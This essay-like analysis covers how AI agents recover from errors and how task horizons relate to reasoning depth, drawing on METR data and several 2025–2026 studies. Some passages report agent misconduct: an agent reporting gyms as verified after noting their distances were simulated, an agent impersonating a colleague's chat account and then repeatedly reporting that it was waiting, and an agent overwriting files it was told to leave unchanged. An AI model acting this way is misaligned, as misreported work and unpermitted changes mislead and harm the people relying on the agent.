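A fixed recovery rate stretches the success curve over longer tasks without changing its shape, so it doesn't explain a falling hazard rate. Recovery would explain one only if agents repaired a growing share of their errors as a run went on.

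Repairs also take extra steps, though few when errors are rare. At a 1% error rate, an agent that repairs half of its errors in two steps each needs only about one extra step per hundred. These extra steps don't add to a task's length in human time, but they use up the agent's limited time and tokens. The agent can also make new mistakes during a long repair. At the same error rate, it has less than a 50% chance of getting through a 78-step repair, the longest that Duan and colleagues recorded, without making one.

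### How often agents repair their errors

Duan and colleagues collected 1,259 recorded runs and identified 1,403 errors in them. The agents repaired 725 of these errors (51.7%). Two language models marked the errors independently, and three researchers then checked every annotation by hand. An error counted as repaired only if the record showed that the agent had removed it or found a valid way around it, whether or not the agent finished the task.

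Most of the runs come from OSWorld, a set of tasks in desktop applications and browsers, where agents see screenshots and use a mouse and keyboard. The rest are web tasks by an agent built on GPT-5. Kimi K2.5, the one open-weight model in the study, comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The two per-run columns follow from the study's counts:

| Model | Tasks | Runs | Errors | Errors per run | Share repaired | Unrepaired errors per run |
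|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | OSWorld | 304 | 588 | 1.93 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | OSWorld | 339 | 343 | 1.01 | 65.9% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | OSWorld | 343 | 271 | 0.79 | 60.9% | 0.31 |
| GPT-5 | Web | 273 | 201 | 0.74 | 32.8% | 0.49 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 left about a third as many unrepaired errors per run as the older Claude model, released about seven months earlier. It made about half as many errors and left 34% of them unrepaired, compared with 54% for the older model. In the compounding model, the improvement in repair alone would make the horizon about 1.6 times as long, and the reduction in errors alone would make it 1.9 times as long. Repair thus accounts for a little under half of the progress between these two models. The sets of runs don't match exactly, but the difference in repair persists on shared tasks where all three OSWorld models made errors.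 On those tasks, the older Claude repaired 43.8% of its errors and the newer one repaired 64.4%.

The median repair took two steps on OSWorld and three on the web. Agents typically took about one step to recognise the error, and the time they needed to correct it varied more.

Task success rates support the idea that a single unrepaired error can ruin a run. Among 727 runs with errors, agents completed the task in 60.0% of those where they repaired every error, 18.0% of those where they repaired some and 20.6% of those where they repaired none. Repairing only some errors was apparently no better than repairing none. Still, about a fifth of the runs with unrepaired errors succeeded, so the model's assumption that all such errors are fatal is too strong. The comparison also can't show how much repair contributed to success, because an easy task makes both more likely.

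Duan and colleagues think that agents learn from their repairs during a run. Once an agent had repaired one error, it repaired 76.0% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of later errors of other types. This gap could also arise without learning if some types of error are easy for a given agent to fix, because its first repair is then more likely to be of one of those types.

The true recovery rate is probably somewhat lower than 51.7%, because annotators have trouble finding errors that leave little trace in the record, and agents are likely to miss the same errors.

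### Why another count found far fewer repairs

Li and Cai (2026), in *ReflectPO*, found a much lower repair rate for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They ran it on BFCL-v3 and τ²-bench, two sets of tasks in which an agent calls software tools over many turns, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra judge each step. Almost a fifth of the steps contained errors, and the agent later repaired 18.74% of those.

The recovery rate per step was nearly the same on both sets, but the agent repaired every error in 17.95% of the error-containing runs on BFCL-v3 and in only 3.37% on τ²-bench. This is probably because it made more errors on τ²-bench, where 29% of steps were wrong, compared with 16% on BFCL-v3. An agent that repairs 17% of its errors independently has about a 3% chance of repairing both of two errors. A low recovery rate therefore helps little when errors are frequent. If a fifth of this agent's steps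 were wrong and every unrepaired error were fatal, its success rate would fall to 50% after about three steps without repair and four with it.

Part of the gap between 18.74% and 51.7% is probably due to model size, since Qwen3-8B is far smaller than the others. The studies also count errors differently. Duan and colleagues treat repeated failed attempts at the same problem as one error, whereas Li and Cai count wrong steps. If an agent gets stuck and repeats a wrong action ten times, that adds one unrepaired error to Duan and colleagues' count and up to ten to Li and Cai's.

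Recovery also depends on the environment. A screenshot can immediately show that text has gone into the wrong field, while a tool may accept a well-formed but mistaken request. In Duan and colleagues' data, the recovery rate was 54.8% on OSWorld and 32.8% on the web. But the web records came from a different model and scaffold, and they lacked screenshots, which made some repairs harder to confirm. Given these differences, neither percentage can serve as a general recovery rate for agents.

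### Failed runs by GPT-4 and o1

METR's data suggest that agents had begun to handle failure better even before these models. Kwa and colleagues assigned each run in their random samples of GPT-4's and o1's failures to one category:

| Main cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Abandoning the task too early | 8 | 16 |
| Faulty reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
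| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 32 |

GPT-4 often kept rerunning a command that produced an error without trying anything else. This was the main cause of 39% of its failures but only 6% of o1's. The samples are small, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be chance, and it supports Kwa and colleagues' judgement that newer models adapt better to mistakes.

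Some of the improvement may come from the scaffold. GPT-4 proposed one action at a time, while METR's scaffold for o1 had the model propose six, score each twice and carry out the best, so a command that had just failed was scored against alternatives. METR used this scaffold because o1 otherwise seemed to struggle to use tools and respond to feedback.

The counts also don't give a recovery rate, because they leave out every run in which an agent made a mistake, fixed it and succeeded. Half of o1's failures were classed as giving up early, which includes handing in work without checking it. An agent that submits a program without running it never sees the error message that could have helped it fix the program. Part of the reason o1 gave up more often may be that the tasks it failed were harder.

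### Errors that produce no message

Many mistakes don't trigger an error message. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The software had carried out each action, so no error message alerted the agent to its mistake.

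The same study examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together, mostly on research questions. The error that led to the failure occurred at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 68 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the end, but the agents made no use of that evidence in 60 of them. They never mentioned it in 41 runs, and in the other 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One agent, for example, noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

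Noticing a problem often didn't help either. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and agents responded in 34, usually by retrying or making a new plan. No response fully removed the error. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind the old one, so the agents got stuck again in a slightly different way.

These figures are better evidence of how repair fails than of how often agents recover. The study looked only at failures and traced each one to an error that lasted until the end, so almost by definition nobody had corrected that error. Outside information helps only if the agent connects it to the earlier mistake, much as Gemma had to connect a premise to its false conclusion. The details are uncertain because a Claude model annotated the runs. In the 88 runs where humans had labeled the decisive mistake, the model placed the error's origin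 within one step of the label 59% of the time.

### Damage that outlasts the mistake

An agent can also understand its mistake but be unable to undo it. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent based on GPT-5.4 mini had to repair software for astronomical images and list a set of image files, while leaving six deliberately damaged test files unchanged. The agent ran the listing program with a wrong setting, and the program overwrote the damaged files with valid ones. The agent later made new damaged files, but their contents differed from the originals, and it met nine of the ten requirements.

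Ordinary engineering includes many operations that are hard to undo. Deleting a column from a database destroys its values, and rewriting a project's version history can destroy old work. In this respect, errors in a deduction are easier to repair than errors in an agent's task, because the premises are still in the prompt and a model can start again from them.

Zhuang and colleagues built a tool that saves the agent's files and its context (the text it can currently read) after each step. An agent that gets stuck can return to an earlier point with a short note on what went wrong. In the astronomy task, an agent with this tool went back to just before the listing, used the correct setting and met all ten requirements.

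The researchers also took 50 runs in which an agent had failed the same requirement five times in a row, and continued each one with and without the tool. The agents recovered in 30% of cases with the tool and 8% without it. The feedback after every submission named the first unmet requirement, so the agents without the tool knew what was missing but mostly remained stuck. The 8% is far below the recovery rate one would expect for an average error, because the researchers selected runs that were already stuck.

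Across 82 engineering tasks, the tool raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. If failures followed the constant-error model, the fatal error rate fell by a factor of 3.6 and the horizon grew by the same factor, with no change to the language model. On a separate set of terminal tasks, the success rate rose only from 78.7% to 83.1%, which implies a 1.3-fold gain in horizon under the same model. When the tool restored the context but not the files, success fell to 43.9%, well below the rate without the tool, presumably because the agent no longer had a record of changes that were still in its files.

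The tool can't undo effects outside the agent's own files, such as requests the agent has sent to other services. It also relies on an external check to detect that the agent is stuck, so these gains reflect more than the agent's ability to repair mistakes without outside help.

A recovery rate describes a model together with its scaffold and environment. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, notes that the same model can complete longer tasks in a better scaffold. A better scaffold could therefore lengthen a model's task horizon without changing its reliable depth, which researchers measure without tools.

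### Checking without outside signals

In a closed-form deduction, the model has to find its errors by itself. The survey by Chen and colleagues concludes that this kind of self-correction doesn't reliably improve reasoning. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found gains both with and without outside resources, but the gains were steadier when the model had those resources.

How well self-correction works depends heavily on how easy an answer is to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, asked models to recheck their own answers without feedback. One task was to assign true or false to each variable so that a logical formula is true. Finding such an assignment can be very hard, but checking one only requires putting the values into the formula. Rechecking removed 66% of errors on average, and models almost never changed a correct answer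 to a wrong one.

Results were worse on general reasoning and expert knowledge. On one set of multiple-choice reasoning problems, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected about a fifth of its wrong answers but changed more than a third of its right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy fell from 35.0% to 34.5%.

The repair model needs another term to allow for this. If checking spoils a share f of the steps that were right, the effective error rate becomes

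(1 − r)e + f(1 − e)

Checking helps only if f(1 − e) is smaller than re, where e is the share of steps that are wrong, r is the share of wrong steps that checking repairs, and f is the share of correct steps that it spoils. If a model gets 1% of steps wrong and repairs half of them, f has to be below about 0.5%, or one correct step in 200. The fewer errors a model makes, the lower f has to be. A failed test gives an agent a reason to check a particular piece of work, which reduces the risk of changing correct work.

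Self-correction should work relatively well for deduction, because a single inference is easy to compare with its premises. Missing inferences are harder to catch. When DeepSeek-R1 overlooked a connection in Rameshkumar and colleagues' networks, it often concluded that no path existed, and its reasoning contained no false line for a check to find. The model would have had to search the list again to discover the omission.

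### Backtracking within a chain of thought

Reasoning models check their work and backtrack while they think, so the two settings differ only in degree. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) points out that backtracking allows a later step to correct an earlier one. The recovery rate in a closed-form deduction can therefore be well above zero.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested this on nine open-weight models. They took problems in mathematics, science and logic that all the models had solved, and cut off each model's chain of thought at one of five points. They then tampered with the text, for instance by adding a wrong step or an invented mathematical fact, and had the model continue eight times. In most conditions, the majority of the eight continuations reached the right answer on nearly every problem.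 Early tampering did more harm than late tampering, and larger models coped better.

Short expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check", seem important to these recoveries. After another model paraphrased the chain of thought, they were rarer and accuracy fell, even though the content was the same. Recovering from wrong steps and irrelevant text sometimes lengthened the chain of thought by more than 200%, which is a serious problem when a long deduction already comes close to the token limit.

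The near-perfect results probably overstate how well models repair their own mistakes, because all the problems were within the models' ability and another model wrote the false steps. A model that misreads a premise may misread it again when it checks, so its own errors are harder to spot than another model's. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) also found that errors in the first step did disproportionate damage in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models, which are trained to reason.

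Models have become better at finding errors. Von Recum and colleagues report results from a test where a model must locate the first mistake in a written logical deduction. GPT-4 was right 40.7% of the time and OpenAI's o3 82.7%. Reasoning training doesn't guarantee this skill, since two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs scored 25% and 31%. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that models without reasoning training could also recover from errors inserted into mathematical reasoning.

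Let r_d be the recovery rate in deduction and r_a the rate in agent tasks. If the raw error rate is the same in both and small, the earlier relation between reliable depth on a plain chain and task horizon, with c dependent steps per minute, becomes

c × task horizon / reliable depth = (1 − r_d) / (1 − r_a)

With no repair in deduction (r_d = 0) and a recovery rate of 0.52 for agents (r_a = 0.52), the ratio of horizon to depth is about twice what it would be without repair. If r_a then rises to 0.75 while r_d stays at zero, the ratio rises to four times the no-repair level, so horizons grow faster than depth. If models repair the same share of errors in both settings, the ratio stays at the no-repair level however much they improve.

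None of these studies measured both rates in the same model. ScaleLogic's proofs would be convenient for measuring r_d, since each statement has only one derivation and a program could find every false line in a chain of thought. Researchers could then count how many of those lines the model withdraws before it answers and compare the result with the same model's recovery rate as an agent.

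## Why a logical step and a human minute are different units

The compounding model converts a task horizon into a reliable depth by multiplying it by c, the number of dependent steps in a minute of human work. This works only if c is about the same for short and long tasks and for different kinds of work. The makeup of METR's suite suggests it is not. The January 2026 version still includes the 66 single-step tasks, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). These take one to 30 seconds each, which amounts to two to 60 steps a minute. An eight-hour task would contain 960 dependent steps at two a minute, the low end of that range, but 38 at 0.08 a minute, the lowest rate implied by Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results on synthetic tasks.

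### Minutes without steps and difficulty without minutes

Reading, typing, looking things up and waiting for programs to finish lengthen a task but add little to its longest chain of decisions. Independent parts of the task don't add to the chain either.

Questions about videos are an extreme case. In its 2025 comparison of domains, METR notes that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos of under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes, a modest drop. Long irrelevant stretches could explain this, so METR ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, a test that marks which parts of each video matter for the answer. The length of those parts made little or no difference to accuracy. METR suspects that a question takes about the same number of "fundamental steps" however long the video is. If so, the number of steps per minute of video falls as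 videos get longer. Video length is a poor measure of human time, though, since a viewer can skip ahead.

Other tasks are short but hard. A programmer who knows about an obscure setting may fix a fault in ten minutes, while one who doesn't may never fix it. METR's usual measure of length misses this difficulty because it averages only the successful attempts. If only one person in four succeeds, and takes ten minutes, the task counts as a ten-minute task. METR did adjust for failures when it compared domains. People completed 72.36% of the tasks in OSWorld, the set of desktop tasks, so METR divided all the human times by 0.7236. The same adjustment would turn the ten-minute task into a 40-minute one.

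A rare insight has a similar effect, since a three-line solution can depend on an idea that few people would have. METR suspects that the hard problems in LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, differ from the easy ones in more than length. That would explain why models' success there falls so steeply as the time humans need increases. If so, converting minutes to steps would wrongly attribute the whole drop to extra steps.

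### Two tasks of one hour

Suppose two tasks each take a skilled person an hour. The first is to trace a wrong total back through a program, which takes 40 decisions that each depend on the result of the one before. The second is to make 40 unrelated 90-second corrections, each with its own automatic test. The first task has a depth of 40, or 0.67 dependent steps a minute, while the second has a depth of 1, or 0.017 a minute.

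An agent that gets 99% of steps right has a 67% chance of completing the chain. Without the tests, it would have the same chance of completing the corrections, because all 40 have to be right. The fortyfold difference in depth has no effect on the result. But if the tests catch nine errors in ten and the agent gets one more try at each correction that fails, the share of corrections left wrong drops from 1% to about 0.11%.

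| | Chain of 40 decisions | 40 corrections, no tests | 40 corrections with tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 40 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of completing the hour's work | 67% | 67% | 96% |
| 50% horizon on work of this kind | 1.7 hours | 1.7 hours | 16 hours |

The agent's reliable depth on a plain chain is 69 in every column, but its horizon varies more than ninefold. Under METR's rule for work that people can split up, the corrections would count as a 90-second task done 40 times. Most real jobs fall between these extremes, so a horizon measured on a mixed suite of tasks depends on how much of the work is a chain and how much the agent can check piece by piece.

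The mix of work may also change as tasks get longer. If longer tasks contain a larger share of separate, testable parts, horizons will grow faster than depth. But if they are more like METR's typical long task, in which each fix exposes a new problem, the number of human minutes per logical step could stay constant or even fall.

### Equal multiples of time are not equal gains

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. The more flexible curve from Nguyen and Fithian lets the data determine the relationship:

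log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time and α is the model's ability. The function f converts human time into difficulty and is the same for every model. It can bend but never falls. If f is a straight line, the formula is METR's type of curve with one slope for all models. The fitted f is close to a straight line except for the flat stretch between two and 30 minutes.

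Increasing a time horizon tenfold is therefore much easier from three minutes than from 30. The new curve changed the estimates most for six models with horizons between two and 15 minutes, and moved some of those estimates outside METR's 95% intervals. It made almost no difference for the strongest models.

The flat stretch matters for any comparison that begins with GPT-4. With a constant c, reliable depth should have risen as much as the horizon did between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which was 91-fold on the January 2026 suite. But if difficulty reflects the number of dependent steps, a 30-minute task has barely more of them than a three-minute one. Reaching a 30-minute horizon would then have taken little extra depth, and the rest of the rise, from 30 to 320 minutes, is about 11-fold. Nguyen and Fithian do not explain the flat stretch, and it may have nothing to do with steps. For example,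 the shorter tasks in METR's suite might require more unusual knowledge.

Nguyen and Fithian propose two checks for any horizon. The first is whether the time a task takes humans predicts how hard it is for AI. METR's suite passes this check overall, but not within the flat stretch. The second is whether multiplying that time by a given factor represents the same gain at every task length, and the suite fails this check. They add that nothing guarantees a straight line beyond 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks available, so a future jump in horizon could again be easier or harder than it looks.

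They also found that METR's published horizons, once rescaled, are almost identical to their own estimates of ability, the α in the formula. METR's horizons match these estimates more closely than they match the new horizons. METR's chart may therefore measure ability on these tasks better than it measures minutes. α is arguably the better number to compare with reliable depth because it needs no conversion from human time and depends less on the human times, which for 29% of the tasks are an expert's value and not a usable set of measurements.

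Researchers could use the same method to test the link to depth directly, by counting the dependent steps in each of METR's tasks and using that count in place of human time. It would be good evidence that horizons depend on depth if the count predicted difficulty better than minutes do, but a constant c would be irrelevant if the count predicted it worse.

### Horizons in other kinds of work

In July 2025, METR compared horizons across different kinds of work, using nine existing benchmarks. It found or estimated how long people need for the tasks and fitted success curves to published scores. The best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on software, science questions and competition mathematics. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve operating websites and desktop programs.

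These horizons would match if an hour contained the same number of steps in every domain and models were equally accurate at every step. The OSWorld paper attributes 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, a kind of step no deduction contains. METR doubts that inaccurate clicks explain the equally short horizons on WebArena, a set of website tasks in which the agent can work from a page's underlying code.

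Growth rates also differed between domains. The horizon doubled about every three months on mock papers for the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and about every 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software. Horizons for computer use were much shorter than for software work but grew about as fast. METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. These figures describe models up to mid-2025, and several rest on limited data. METR had no timings for the AIME questions, so it assumed that the longest took five times as long as the shortest, and it used a different method for driving. Even so, the rates differ too much for one doubling time to describe AI in general, and a depth test that kept pace with competition mathematics would be a poor guide to progress in driving.

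The time a task takes a human doesn't always predict its difficulty for a model well enough for a time horizon to mean much. METR left a benchmark out of its main analysis if, for most models, doubling a task's length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28. On METR's own suite, the average was about 1.8. This multiplier also determines how much an improvement lengthens the horizon. Halving the odds of failure at every task length makes the horizon about 2.2 times as long at METR's average and almost seven times as long at the cutoff. Two domains can therefore have very different horizon doubling times even if models improve equally in both.

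More recent evidence suggests that shallow slopes are common outside software. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had workers evaluate AI on a broad set of text-based tasks from real jobs. Success did not fall particularly steeply with task length, overall or within individual domains. They point out that METR's tasks are relatively deterministic, such as finding a subtle bug, while theirs often have no single right answer and need a wider mix of knowledge. Averaging over different models may have made their slopes look shallower than they are, and they studied only tasks on which language models could plausibly save at least 10% of a worker's time. Even so, their results cast doubt on the idea that each extra hour of ordinary office work adds a fixed number of risky steps.

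Benchmarks also measure human minutes in different ways. METR timed people on most of its tasks, but the times in GDPval, a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, were reported by experts and then checked by reviewers. A conversion between logical steps and minutes that worked for METR's times would need checking again before use with GDPval's.

### Depth limits on realistic tasks

The best evidence for applying depth to practical work comes from *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026). Guo, Wu and Yiu define the Deterministic Horizon as the depth at which a model's unaided accuracy falls to 50%, which corresponds to reliable depth at the 50% level. In their main synthetic task, a model has to rearrange a row of 8, 12 or 16 items into a given order by swapping neighbours, writing out the row after every swap. Depth is the smallest number of swaps needed. For instance, turning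 3-1-4-2-5 into 1-2-3-4-5 takes three.

Across twelve models, the critical depth on this task ranged from 19 to 31. Guo and colleagues then tested four of the models on realistic tasks, with 500 each from SWE-bench (software repairs), WebArena and Spider (database queries). The critical depths there ranged from 19 to 30:

| Model | Swaps | Software repairs | Websites | Database queries | Accuracy on repairs, unaided | Accuracy on repairs, with a solver |
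|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22 | 19 | 19 | 21 | 24% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 24 | 23 | 26 | 30% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29 | 26 | 24 | 28 | 34% | 91% |
| o3-mini | 31 | 28 | 26 | 30 | 37% | 93% |

Every model's depth on realistic tasks is within five steps of its depth on the swaps, and the models rank in the same order in all four columns of depths. Chapra and colleagues found much weaker agreement between their families of synthetic tasks.

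Part of the agreement comes from how Guo and colleagues chose the tasks. They kept only those in which a model must track an exact state through a series of changes. A software repair, for example, had to involve at least three variables and changes across at least two files, and the program had to behave the same way every time. They limit their claims to such tasks and make no prediction for open-ended ones.

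It is also unclear what a step is in the realistic tasks, because Guo and colleagues define the possible steps only for the synthetic ones. The database queries have an average of 7.8 join conditions (rules for matching rows between tables), so the steps in a critical depth of 21 to 30 must be smaller than joins. Even in the synthetic sorting task, the number of swaps is not an inference depth, because swaps of separate pairs can happen at the same time. A standard sorting method puts 16 items in order in at most 16 rounds of simultaneous swaps, so a problem with a depth of 60 swaps needs no more than 16 sequential rounds.

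The depths look less precise than the table suggests. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B has a critical depth of 28 swaps, compared with 22 for GPT-4o, but it solved fewer of the problems deeper than 20 swaps (24.6% compared with 28.3%). Both results can be right only if Llama's accuracy drops far more abruptly than GPT-4o's. Guo and colleagues also capped visible answers at 8,192 tokens and ran OpenAI's reasoning models at medium effort, so they describe those models' depths as lower bounds. The newest model they tested is from November 2025.

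GPT-4o is also unreliable at a depth of around 20. Guo and colleagues fitted its results with a per-step error rate that starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each step. Their formula gives a depth of 22 at 50% accuracy, about nine at 80% and 2.4 at 95%.

On problems deeper than 20 swaps, the models' unaided accuracy was between 17% and 42%. Telling a model the length of the shortest solution added 3.6 to 6.9 percentage points, and encouraging it to reason for longer added about one. Giving it a program that solves the problem exactly raised accuracy to between 76% and 94%. On problems of more than 50 swaps, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 6.6% to 82.3%.

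With the solver, the model no longer has to track the state, only call the program correctly and pass on the solution. Most of the remaining errors came from formatting and copying. The gain is therefore the most that a tool could achieve, and it doesn't show that an agent would recognise the need for a solver or write one that works. But METR's agents can write and run programs, so they can often let the computer keep track of the state. The study supports using depth to predict how models do on realistic work unaided, but it suggests that depth is often the wrong limit to look at for agents with tools.

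Guo and colleagues believe the limit comes from the architecture of current models, whose attention to earlier states weakens as the text grows. Their main evidence is that training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 correct solutions raised its accuracy on the deeper problems by only 0.9 points. But the model is small and received little training. It also learned by imitating solutions, so the result is weak evidence about what RL could achieve.

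### Choosing a step and planning ahead

Some decisions take a person a few minutes but determine whether the next ten hours of work succeed. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that choosing the best-looking next step is a different ability from planning. A programmer may take steps that are each sensible by themselves, such as storing data in the format that is easiest to set up, and discover much later that the format can't support a required feature.

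The argument starts with an agent that scores each available action and takes the one with the highest score. If it scores action A above action B, one can always construct an environment in which A leads nowhere and B leads to a large reward, so the agent gets nothing. Beam search, which keeps several of the highest-scoring paths open, doesn't guarantee success either, because enough high-scoring dead ends can displace the right path at the first step. An agent that looks one step further before choosing can succeed in some environments where every agent of the first kind fails.

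These worst-case results prove that such traps can exist, but not that they are common. To test a model on such traps, Wang, Wu and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B answer questions by following links through a network of facts, and added first steps that looked good but led to poor results. When the model chose one step at a time, it chose one of these misleading steps 55.6% of the time, and it recovered from its first error of any kind in only 5.4% of cases. With a planning method called FLARE, it chose a misleading step 17.8% of the time and recovered in 29.7% of cases. When the researchers forced the model to start with the correct step, the simpler methods they compared all did equally well, so the first choice accounted for most of the difference between those methods.

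FLARE simulates a few steps beyond each candidate action, uses the outcomes to revise that action's value, and commits to only one action before planning again. Depth tests require little of this. The Prolog problems offer no choice of rules. ScaleLogic's problems and the branching networks do require a model to look ahead, but a wrong branch wastes only time and tokens. Drawing a valid conclusion never makes another conclusion unavailable, whereas an agent's action can use up a resource or rule out a later option. A model could therefore have a large reliable depth and still be poor at choosing between actions with different consequences.

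Wang, Wu and colleagues claim that better step-by-step reasoning can't produce coherent planning, even with RL. Their own results are less clear-cut. In ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, an agent without explicit planning succeeded 61.3% of the time, and one with FLARE succeeded 77.8% of the time. A model trained with RL that reasoned before acting reached 77.4%, nearly the same as FLARE. A chain of thought can include lookahead, since a model can write out what would follow from each option before picking one.

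## Whether reinforcement-learned chain of thought drives both

Models can complete much deeper deductions when they write out their reasoning and have had reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. This training probably also explains a good part of the faster growth in task horizons since GPT-4, but the evidence is indirect. Nobody has shown that training a model on deduction alone makes it a better agent.

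### Why writing adds depth

A transformer, the network design behind current language models, produces each token by passing the text through a fixed stack of layers. The calculations within a layer happen in parallel, so the number of layers limits how many operations can run in sequence, however hard the question is. A model that answers immediately has to fit the whole deduction into a single pass.

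The model runs a new pass for each token it writes, and each pass can read everything written so far. Suppose a model can make three dependent inferences per pass. In one pass, it could conclude that Alice the cat is an animal, which has depth three, but it could not reach a conclusion of depth 30. If it writes down every third result, it can reach depth 30 in ten such passes, plus some extra tokens to spell out the results. The layers then limit only the size of each written step, and the total depth can grow with the length of the text.

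Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task shows how much difference writing out the steps can make. DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four additions when it had to give the total immediately, while DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of the same model, managed more than 100. V3 has far more than four layers, so models that answer directly evidently fall well short of what their design allows.

Unlike V3, R1 writes a chain of thought and has had RL to improve it. Sinha and colleagues found that a chain of thought let models complete considerably longer sums, especially models trained with RL, so both the chain of thought and the RL seem to contribute. Taking a majority vote over several separate answers helped only a little, which suggests that the gain comes from doing steps in sequence and not simply from more computation.

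Prompting a model to write out its steps doesn't teach it which steps are worth writing, but RL can. In the method that Wang and colleagues used, the model makes eight attempts at each problem. An attempt earns 1 if the final answer is right and in the required format, and 0 otherwise. Training then makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. If two of the eight succeed, the average is 0.25, so training pushes each success up three times as strongly as it pushes each failure down. If all eight fail, the model learns nothing from that problem. A habit such as checking a second rule becomes more common if attempts that include it succeed more often.

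### Training a small model on deeper proofs

Wang and colleagues used their ScaleLogic problems to measure how much training it takes to reach a given depth. They started with Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, with thinking mode off. For each maximum depth D, they trained a separate copy on problems of depth 1 to D and counted the updates it took to get 90% of new problems right. Each update used 2,048 attempts. The new problems came from the same mix of depths, so accuracy at depth D itself may have been below 90%.

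In the simplest logic, where every rule has the form "if this, then that", the model needed 12 updates for a depth of 16 and 80 for a depth of 96. The richest logic adds "and", "not", "or" and rules that apply to everyone. There the model needed 98 updates for a depth of 8 and 414 for a depth of 14. In every logic, the results closely fit a power law:

T = a × D^γ

T is the number of updates and a is a constant. Doubling the depth multiplies the number of updates by 2^γ. The exponent γ was 1.05 for the simplest logic and 2.60 for the richest, so doubling the depth takes about twice as many updates for the simplest logic and six times as many for the richest.

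The extra difficulty comes from the logic, not the wording. When Wang and colleagues added empty phrases such as "and True" to the simple rules, γ barely changed. With a real "and", the model has to establish both conditions, and each may need its own proof.

A model trained on problems up to a given depth can solve somewhat deeper ones. In the richest logic, copies trained to depths of 12 and 14 did no better than guessing at about three times those depths, even with a much larger token allowance. Training to greater depths extended the range roughly in proportion. RL therefore increases the depth at which a model can reason reliably, but the model doesn't learn a procedure that works at any depth.

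To find out what the model had learned, Wang and colleagues compared several kinds of training on the same problems, with a maximum depth of 8:

| Training | Accuracy on new logic problems | Average on eight other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 49.4% |
| Imitation of correct proofs | 97.3% | 24.1% |
| RL with random rewards | 32.2% | 48.1% |
| RL that rewards only the format | 37.4% | 49.4% |
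| RL that rewards correct answers | 90.3% | 55.7% |

Six of the eight benchmarks test mathematics and two test science. The model that imitated proofs scored highest on the logic problems but lost half its score on the benchmarks. Some of that loss may be due to the learning rate, which was ten times higher for imitation than for RL. Still, only RL with correct answers improved scores on both the logic problems and the benchmarks.

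The models also learned to write differently. In its correct answers, the imitating model stated 6.6 inferences on average, and the model rewarded for correct answers stated 50.5. The imitating model learned from proofs that contain only the successful path, while a model that has to find the path itself also explores other candidates. Rewarding correct answers made answers grow from about 1,700 tokens to 5,600 during training, whereas random and format-only rewards made them shorter. Almost 95% of the inferences stated by the model rewarded for correct answers were true, although the reward never checked them. RL evidently taught this model to search in writing, and this seems to be what helped on the other benchmarks.

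Training to a depth of 14 in the richest logic gave the largest gain on those benchmarks, 10.66 points. Training in the simplest logic gained less than three points at any depth, leaving the average near 52%. Depth alone therefore transfers poorly. Practising long chains of simple rules makes a model better at such chains, but problems that also require it to combine conditions and rule out alternatives improve its reasoning much more widely.

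### What it would cost to keep pace with horizons

With a doubling time of four months, task horizons grow eightfold a year. In the simple compounding model, reliable depth would have to do the same. ScaleLogic's exponents give a rough idea of the cost:

| Rules in the logic | Exponent γ | Updates for twice the depth | Updates for eight times the depth | Computation for eight times the depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
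| If-then only | 1.05 | 2.1 times | 9 times | 20 times |
| With "and" | 1.67 | 3.2 times | 32 times | 110 times |
| With "not" as well | 1.77 | 3.4 times | 40 times | 110 times |
| With "or" as well | 2.11 | 4.3 times | 80 times | 230 times |
| With rules for everyone as well | 2.60 | 6.1 times | 220 times | 660 times |

Computation rises faster than the number of updates because deeper problems have longer prompts and answers. The last column uses separate exponents that Wang and colleagues fitted to the number of arithmetic operations.

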